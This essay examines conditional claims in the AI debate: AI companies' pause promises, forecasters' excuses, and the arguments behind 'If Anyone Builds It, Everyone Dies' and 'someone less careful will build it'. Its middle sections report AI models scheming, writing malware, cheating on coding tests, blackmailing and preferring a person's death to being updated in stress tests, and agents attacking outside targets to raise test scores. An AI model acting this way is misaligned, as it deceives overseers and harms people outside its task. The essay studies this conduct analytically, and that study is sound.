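expected score = (true probability − forecast)² + true probability × (1 − true probability)

The first part is the forecaster's error. The second is unavoidable uncertainty, which is 0.25 for the better policy and 0.19 for the worse one. The dishonest forecaster gains only from the second part, so the government can remove the temptation by estimating that part and subtracting it. The estimate requires at least two results for each policy the government tries. That is easy with traffic, where drivers choose a road every morning, but it would be impossible with a single decision about whether America should halt AI development.

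### "We will stop if others do"

A conditional promise is an if–then claim whose author controls the outcome. If an AI company says "We will stop if others do" and the others don't stop, the company has neither kept nor broken its promise, so it deserves no credit for keeping its word and its critics can't call it a liar for carrying on.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The charter says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". That is more precise than most such promises, but OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and didn't name anyone to decide whether a rival qualified. The charter gives no way to settle a dispute over whether Anthropic, for example, qualified in 2026. OpenAI could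 argue that it was ahead itself, or that it didn't share Anthropic's values.

Anthropic's first promise to pause didn't depend on other companies. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, set out the safety measures its models would need as they became more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate measures in place in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

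Anthropic replaced this promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The company now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It commits to following the industry-wide recommendations only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it is still free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but this does not commit it to pausing.

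| Promise | Condition | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter: stop competing and help | a safety-conscious project with similar values is close to AGI first | disputable, and nobody has the job of deciding |
| Anthropic's policy before February 2026: pause | its own safety measures are not ready in time | withdrawn |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026: follow the industry-wide recommendations | it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so | not met |

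Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word. Others had understood the earlier promise to apply only if rivals paused too. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one participant replied that it would be odd to read such a large exception into a promise to delay development "if needed". That seems right, because a company that wants its promise to depend on its competitors should say so at the start.

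Even so, "withdrawn" is more accurate than "broken". Anthropic had always called its policy a living document, and it wrote in February that the situation it was worried about, in which one developer pauses while others carry on, had not yet arisen. But withdrawing a promise can harm the people who relied on it. If an insurer cancels your fire insurance the day before your house burns down, it hasn't refused a valid claim, but you have lost the protection you were paying for. The old promise was valuable mainly because it might bind the company when pausing was against its interests. A promise offers little protection if the company can withdraw it as soon as keeping it looks burdensome.

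The heads of the leading companies have made looser statements. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too, and Dario Amodei said he and Hassabis could work out a slower pace between them if there were no competition from China. In February, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that both men had suggested no single company could slow down without help from regulators. These remarks are some evidence of what the two would do, and both supported slower progress again in September. But neither January remark committed a company to anything, and a single country could prevent Hassabis's condition from being met.

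Conditions can also excuse companies from promises they have already made. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might relax its own requirements. One careless company could therefore lead a more careful one to weaken its safeguards. On paper, permission to relax safeguards when rivals do can look similar to a promise to match rivals' precautions, so it is important to check whether a condition tightens or relaxes a company's obligations.

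### Making a promise checkable before its condition arises

Promises to stop if others stop can also leave each side waiting for the other forever. If Anthropic promises to stop once OpenAI has stopped, and OpenAI promises to stop once Anthropic has stopped, both can carry on without breaking their promises. They would also keep their promises if both stopped, so the promises alone don't determine which will happen.

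When no one wants to act first, each party can promise to act once enough others have signed the same promise, rather than waiting for them to act. Many American states have passed laws that would give their electoral votes to the presidential candidate with the most votes nationwide. These laws take effect only once states with at least 270 of the 538 electoral votes have joined, so no state has to go first. Anyone can read the laws and add up the electoral votes of the states that have joined long before the condition is met. AI companies could similarly sign a commitment to stop training on a fixed date, with the commitment taking effect once every company on a published list had signed.

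The condition also has to be observable to outsiders. Anthropic's current commitment depends on its own confidence about what "other relevant AI developers" are doing. It would be easier to check if the company named those developers and said what evidence it would accept. After its pause in September, OpenAI resumed training three weeks before announcing it. A rival that had promised to stop for as long as OpenAI did would have stayed idle for those three weeks. An inspector inside each company could have prevented this.

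Preparation is the best sign that a company means what it says. A company that expects to keep a promise to stop would already have decided who gives the order and which training runs the order covers. It could also rehearse by shutting down a large run for a day while outside evaluators watch. Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators employee-level access is useful preparation, because other companies won't stop unless they can check that Anthropic has stopped. The commitment is also unconditional, so people can check now whether Anthropic is keeping it.

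Pairing two promises with opposite conditions ensures that at least one will apply. Edgington's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example of a mother who tells her children that they will go to the beach if it doesn't rain and to the cinema if it does. Whatever the weather, the children will find out whether she keeps her word. A company could promise to stop training if its rivals do and, until then, to devote a stated share of its computing power to safety research. If it failed to devote that share, people would have good reason to doubt the other promise.

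Finally, the company can make the promise hard to withdraw. It could commit to a year's notice of any change, or put the promise in a contract that its rivals can enforce. With a year's notice, Anthropic's old promise to pause would have stayed in force until February 2027, though the company could still have dropped it after that.

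## Telling a fair defence from an evasion

When events seem to go against an if–then claim, its author can reply that the condition was never met, which is sometimes true and sometimes an excuse. Suppose a diet company promises you will lose ten pounds if you follow its plan for two months. You lose two pounds, and the company says you can't have followed the plan. If you ate cake every night, this is a fair defence. If you only had an extra slice of toast, and the plan said nothing about toast, the company is changing its promise after the event.

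### How experts explained their failed forecasts

*Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (Philip Tetlock, 1998) examines how often experts defend themselves this way. Tetlock asked professional observers of world politics to predict the next five years in the Soviet Union, South Africa or Canada, and asked how well they understood the forces at work there. The main questions were whether the Communist Party would keep power, white minority rule would last, and Quebec would leave Canada.

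After the five years, Tetlock asked the experts to rate, on a nine-point scale, possible explanations of what had happened. One was that the background assumptions behind their forecast had failed. Experts whose forecasts had been wrong rated this 6.9 on average, compared with 3.7 among those who had been right. Yet the experts who had been wrong were still almost as confident that they understood the country.

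Forecasters also tended to say that what they had predicted almost happened. Tetlock cautions that some of these defences may be sound. For example, Communist hardliners tried to seize control in Moscow in August 1991, and a better organised coup might have kept the party in power longer. In Quebec's 1995 referendum, 49.4% voted for independence, just short of a majority.

Even honest experts would produce a gap between the two ratings, because forecasts are more likely to go wrong when their assumptions fail. Suppose the assumptions hold for 70 of 100 forecasts, and that forecasts come true 90% of the time when their assumptions hold and 40% of the time when they don't.

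| | Forecast right | Forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions held | 63 | 7 |
| Assumptions failed | 12 | 18 |

Assumptions failed in 18 of the 25 wrong forecasts (72%) but in 12 of the 75 right ones (16%). So the difference between 6.9 and 3.7 doesn't prove that anyone was making excuses.

The experts' steady confidence is more suspicious. In the example, a forecast has a 90% chance of coming true if its assumptions hold, but only a 75% chance overall. An expert who announces 90% and later blames the assumptions has ignored the chance that they would fail. And if the failed assumption was that the Communist Party would stay united, the expert misunderstood the Soviet Union. One surprise should lower an expert's confidence, though not necessarily by much. The experts who were right have something to learn too, since 12 of the 75 right forecasts in the example were lucky.

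### The dispute over "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

The best-known untested claim in the AI dispute is the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. The full version, quoted in *Counting arguments and AI*, is that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. Nobody has built one, so Yudkowsky and Soares can truthfully say that the condition has not been met. They also stated the condition before their forecast could fail.

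The theory behind the claim is that training gives AIs strange drives that nobody intended. These drives produce helpful behavior under ordinary conditions, but an AI with enough power would satisfy them in other ways and kill everyone as a side effect. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes, yet people still invented birth control.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, ask for a theory that has passed tests on the AI we already have. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from an actual superintelligence. But they argue that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable", meaning that in practice no observation could count against it. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, so they have a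 financial interest in the answer. That is a reason to check their argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it.

Barnett and colleagues say Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would most naturally predict that we would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens although millions of people use AI every day. They also accuse the two of explaining results only afterwards. By their account, Yudkowsky and Soares had been writing about AI for years but foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make such capable systems behave in a friendly way, and then said their theory had always been compatible with both.

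Yudkowsky and Soares don't seem to have answered the essay directly, but they had already addressed its main point on their book's website, in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* They argue that an AI that deeply wants to help and an AI with strange drives would both be helpful in ordinary use, so we have to look at how AIs behave in unusual situations. Their examples include an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which schemed and tried to write self-spreading malware, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which often cheated on coding tests. They also cite an imaginary scenario, devised by Anthropic, in which nine out of ten models seemed willing to let a person die rather than accept an update.

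So the theory does make predictions about existing AI, though loose ones. Suppose you think it has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, there is a 90% chance that stress tests will find behavior like blackmail. If it is wrong, there is still a 60% chance, perhaps because models imitate villains in fiction. By the same kind of calculation as for the Soviet hydrogen bomb program, finding such behavior should raise your confidence in the theory from 50% to 60%. Finding none should lower it to 20%:

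0.5 × 0.1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.2

The numbers are invented, but any others would give the same general result. If bad behavior in a test supports a theory, good behavior in the same test must count against it. Yudkowsky and Soares are entitled to cite the stress tests only if seeing the models pass would have made them less confident, and they have not said by how much.

Their case is stronger when they discount friendly conversation. They call language models "noisy sources of evidence" because companies repeatedly train them to sound friendly. Likewise, a shop assistant who never steals while the manager is watching may be honest or merely careful. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, adds that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model that wanted to would gain nothing by trying. So even if the theory is right, we shouldn't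 expect to catch today's AIs plotting to kill everyone.

Barnett and colleagues reply to this kind of argument with an analogy. If a coworker brings homemade cookies to the office, they could be poisoned, but nobody would believe they are without specific evidence. The analogy works against anyone who thinks a friendly AI is *probably* pretending merely because it could be. But we trust the cookies because we know of many coworkers who have brought in food and hardly any who have poisoned it. We have no such record for superintelligent AIs, so we can't dismiss the danger as easily.

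### Are the drives alien or human?

The two sides also interpret the same incidents differently. Barnett and colleagues think all six cases on the website's list look human. In 2025, for example, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok praised Nazism and called itself "MechaHitler", a reference to a human being. They add that such behavior is rare.

However, the book's website has a second list, which this objection hardly applies to. When language models talk to each other, their conversations can turn into gibberish. One Claude model repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to protect them. These cases support the view that AI minds are strange, but they are weaker evidence about what AIs want, because a model that produces gibberish may be malfunctioning.

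Human-like drives would not make AI safe either. S.K. points out that ordinary people have supported genocide. In a discussion of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argued that a single superintelligent human would be dangerous too, probably because of selfish preferences. Conversely, alien drives might not be fatal. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that AIs with strange drives could still refuse to seize power, though its author shares their alarm about having to rely on this. So settling whether AI is alien would leave much of the dispute open.

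Another participant in the forum discussion argued that it is silly to answer a logical argument by saying there is no empirical evidence. This is partly right. An engineer can calculate that a bridge will collapse under a truck before any truck crosses it. But the engineer relies on many earlier measurements of the strength of steel. Barnett and colleagues are asking for the equivalent of those measurements, which logic can't supply.

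One of the theory's weaker steps is to infer what is true of the AIs that companies actually train from what is true of most possible goals. Yudkowsky and Soares write that most goals that could make an AI enjoy playing a friendly role would lead to disaster if the AI pursued them hard enough. *MIRI’s “The Problem” hinges on diagnostic dilution* criticizes similar reasoning in an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where they both work. The critique's example is a man who wonders how many children a new acquaintance has. The answer is a whole number that a computer can store in 32 bits, and almost all such numbers are above a million, so he concludes that she probably has more than a million children. His mistake is to replace a specific condition (she is a human parent) with a vague one (the answer is a 32-bit whole number). Similarly, we need to know how likely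 disaster is given how companies train AI, not just given that an AI has goals.

Defenders can reply that training rules out less than we would like, because companies can select only for how an AI behaves during training. That may be right, and it would repair the argument. But it is a claim about training, and researchers can test it.

### What today's models can show

The book's claim depends on several steps, and existing AI provides far better evidence about some than others.

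| Step in the argument | What existing models can show |
|---|---|
| Training produces drives that nobody intended | a lot, since researchers can put models in unusual situations |
| These drives remain as AI becomes more capable | something, if researchers compare successive models |
| Methods that work on weaker AI fail on much stronger AI | something, but only over the range of ability that exists |
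| An AI able to kill everyone would do so | very little, since no model has had the choice |

Evidence for the first step is fairly strong, and it grew stronger in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets to score better on a test. The company did not want them to learn this behavior. But this earns Yudkowsky and Soares little credit for foresight, because the problem is old. A forum participant cites an experiment from 1998, two years before Yudkowsky's institute existed, in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a target but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles.

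The theory would be more credible if it correctly predicted something that its rivals don't. *Diagnostic dilution* tries to test it this way. Coding models clearly try to produce code that passes its checks, and they sometimes cheat. If they wanted this as broadly as the theory suggests, they should also persuade users to set easier tasks, quietly weaken the requirements, or talk people into asking for code they don't need. The author had used such models a lot and had never seen any of this.

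This is the right kind of test, but one person's experience is limited, and a model that quietly weakened requirements might go unnoticed. The attacks of 2026 also show agents pursuing a score well outside their assigned task. The theory would lead us to expect such attacks, although an AI that breaks into a computer to pass a test doesn't necessarily want power for anything else.

The main dispute is over the third step. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers must solve the problem while AI is too weak to kill everyone, and that the solution must then work the first time on AI that is strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues answer that AI will pass through many stages in between. They compare AI at these stages to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't conquer the world. They say developers will be able to find and fix problems at each stage, as OpenAI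 did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

This optimistic claim is also untested where it matters most, because nobody has yet repaired an AI that could successfully resist. It does predict that successive models will generally become easier to control. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is mixed evidence for that prediction. The model was too deceptive to release, which suggests that progress isn't smooth, but the company's tests caught the problem in time. S.K. worries about a case in which tests would miss the problem. In *AI 2027*, nobody notices that one AI has developed the wrong goals until it has helped to build a more dangerous successor. That story illustrates how the optimists could be wrong without providing evidence that they are.

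Barnett and colleagues show that the book's evidence falls well short of justifying its certainty. They don't show that the danger is small, or that Yudkowsky and Soares are using an unmet condition to evade criticism. Yudkowsky and Soares give good reasons not to be reassured by friendly chatbots, but those reasons don't justify saying that everyone *will* die.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a claim that is easier to support than the book's. In their replies to critics of their paper on how humanity might survive AI, they estimate the chance that developers will align AI with human values if it becomes extremely powerful. They say their arguments lower this chance without proving that alignment will fail. They treat experiments in which models schemed or pretended to share their developers' values as signs that the problem remains unsolved. The drawback of this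 caution is that their claim is harder to refute. If people built a superintelligence and survived, the book's claim would be false, but there might still have been a substantial risk.

### "If we do not build it, someone less careful will"

Supporters of racing rely on an untested claim of their own. An AI company that says "If we do not build it, someone less careful will" usually goes on building, so the condition is never met. Anthropic made a version of this argument in February 2026, writing that the least careful developers might set the pace if one company paused alone. Mechanize has made a simpler version, which does not claim that the others would be less careful. *Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025) quotes Mechanize's view that the only real choice is to speed up automation or "wait for others to initiate it in our absence".

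"Someone" could be almost anyone. *The inevitability fetish* lists another country, another firm and an unknown criminal hacker. If the claim also has no deadline, nobody can ever show that it is wrong, because someone might still build it next year. "Less careful" is just as vague. If five companies all say this about one another, the least careful of them must be mistaken, unless it means an outsider.

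A testable version is that if Anthropic stops training better models on January 1, 2027, a company that gives outside evaluators less access will release a model better than Anthropic's current best by the end of that year. This is very likely true, but a rival will probably release one even if Anthropic continues, so the prediction alone gives Anthropic no reason to build anything.

To justify building, the company has to show that its taking part makes the result safer. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careless developer reaches superintelligence first and 10% if a careful one does. A careless developer has a 60% chance of being first if our company stays out and a 50% chance if it competes:

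risk if we stay out = 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10% = 16%

risk if we compete = 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%

Competing helps slightly, but one more competitor may make everyone hurry. If that raises the two risks by only a tenth, to 22% and 11%, the risk if the company competes is 16.5%, and competing makes things worse. The real figures could favor either choice. The argument that "someone less careful will" leaves out the size of the benefit and the effect of competition, and the decision depends on both.

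Drago accuses Mechanize of the same fault that Mechanize's founders found in Yudkowsky and Soares a month later. Mechanize argues that inventions appear almost spontaneously once their prerequisites exist, but allows that people can hold back a technology such as nuclear energy, which has good substitutes. It says they can't hold back one that offers an overwhelming advantage. Drago says this narrows the claim and makes it unfalsifiable. Whenever people do hold back a technology, Mechanize can say the technology's advantage can't have been overwhelming.

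The complaint about narrowing is a little unfair, because Mechanize made both statements in the same essay, and limiting a claim from the start is careful rather than evasive. But Drago is right that Mechanize needs a way to identify a decisive technology without looking at whether anyone built it. For instance, it could look at how valuable experts at the time said each technology was, then check how often countries held back the ones rated most valuable.

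Drago's historical examples are most useful on timing. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport. People lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. Mechanize could answer that wheels and good concrete eventually spread everywhere, but a company that says someone else will build superintelligence presumably means soon. Drago argues that choices such as funding OpenAI as a nonprofit brought general AI decades closer. "Decades" is a guess, but if these choices brought it even five years closer, refusing to build it would have given the world more time.

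Cases in which somebody did build something first are also evidence. DeepSeek's quick response to OpenAI's o1 shows that others can follow a leader, but not that they would have got there as soon without one. Independent inventions are better evidence for that second claim. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way of making aluminum in 1886, an ocean apart, so the discovery would hardly have been delayed if either had given up. A supporter of racing should look for similar cases among recent advances in AI.

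### Five tests for an unmet condition

These disputes suggest five questions to ask whenever an author says that the condition was never met.

| Test | "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" | "If we do not build it, someone less careful will" |
|---|---|---|
| Did the author state the condition beforehand? | yes | yes |
| Could an opponent tell whether it was met? | only in clear cases | yes, for a named company |
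| Did the author narrow it after the event? | no good evidence of this | no, but the claim leaves plenty of room to |
| Does the theory predict anything under conditions that have been met? | yes, but loosely | yes, with mixed results |
| Would the author accept the same defense from an opponent? | only in part | doubtful |

An author who added or narrowed the condition after the event is evading. If the author's theory predicts little about the present, the author may still be honest, but readers have less reason to believe the claim. Neither problem makes the claim false, since people sometimes defend true claims badly.

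The condition should normally have been stated beforehand, which can be checked by finding the earliest text that contains it. A forecast doesn't have to list every condition; one about Moscow in 1993 needn't mention asteroid strikes. An unstated condition is acceptable if listeners at the time would have taken it for granted, but not if it was much of what they wanted to know. For example, someone who forecast that the Communist Party would stay in power can't add later that this assumed the party would not fall apart.

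A fair defence relies on a condition that an opponent can check. If a company built an AI in 2032 that surpassed people at nearly all mental work, and everyone survived, Yudkowsky and Soares could say that it wasn't a real superintelligence, or that the company understood AI much better than anyone did in 2025. To their credit, their phrase "anything remotely like" makes the second excuse harder to use. But their website also says a breakthrough may produce AIs that "bear little resemblance" to current ones. They could say now whether such an AI would meet the condition. Agreeing on a threshold in advance would help, as it would for a slowdown.

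The claim is also awkward because nobody would be left to score it if it came true. Ordinary bets on it fail for the same reason, since anyone who bet on the claim and won would not be alive to collect. In the discussion of Barnett and colleagues' essay, one participant suggested that the doubter pay the worrier now, and that the worrier repay a larger sum in 2035 if people were still alive.

A fair defence doesn't narrow the original claim afterwards. Showing that an author has narrowed a claim requires dated quotations of an earlier version and a later one. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares either reinterpret their old claims or made them too vaguely, but they don't say which, and they quote no old claim that has changed. Their charge may be right, but they haven't proved it. In the diet example, the proof would be a copy of the plan from before anyone mentioned toast.

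Both camps could easily do better at making predictions about the present. Yudkowsky and Soares could predict, for instance, that at least one leading model in 2027 will try to disable its monitoring in a realistic test, even after its developer has trained it not to. They could then say how far their confidence would fall if none did. Barnett and colleagues could predict that serious incidents per million users will fall with each new generation of models. Such predictions would show which theory better describes how training works, though they wouldn't settle what a superintelligence would do.

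One way to test a defence is to ask whether its author would accept it from an opponent. Yudkowsky and Soares discount the friendly behaviour of current models because future AI may be very different. They would have to let an optimist discount the blackmail and cheating of current models for the same reason. Mechanize's founders demand advance predictions from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, so they would have to accept that "others will build it anyway" needs such predictions too.

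*Against doom and pause AI* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since people already die of age and disease. His condition has no deadline either, so a critic who rejects the book's claim that everyone dies if anyone builds it, simply because that claim is untested, must reject Bostrom's too. It is better to ask, for each claim, what would happen otherwise. Bostrom's claim is a reason to build superintelligence only if it would save many of the people who would otherwise die. The book's claim is a reason not to build it only if it would kill people who would otherwise live.
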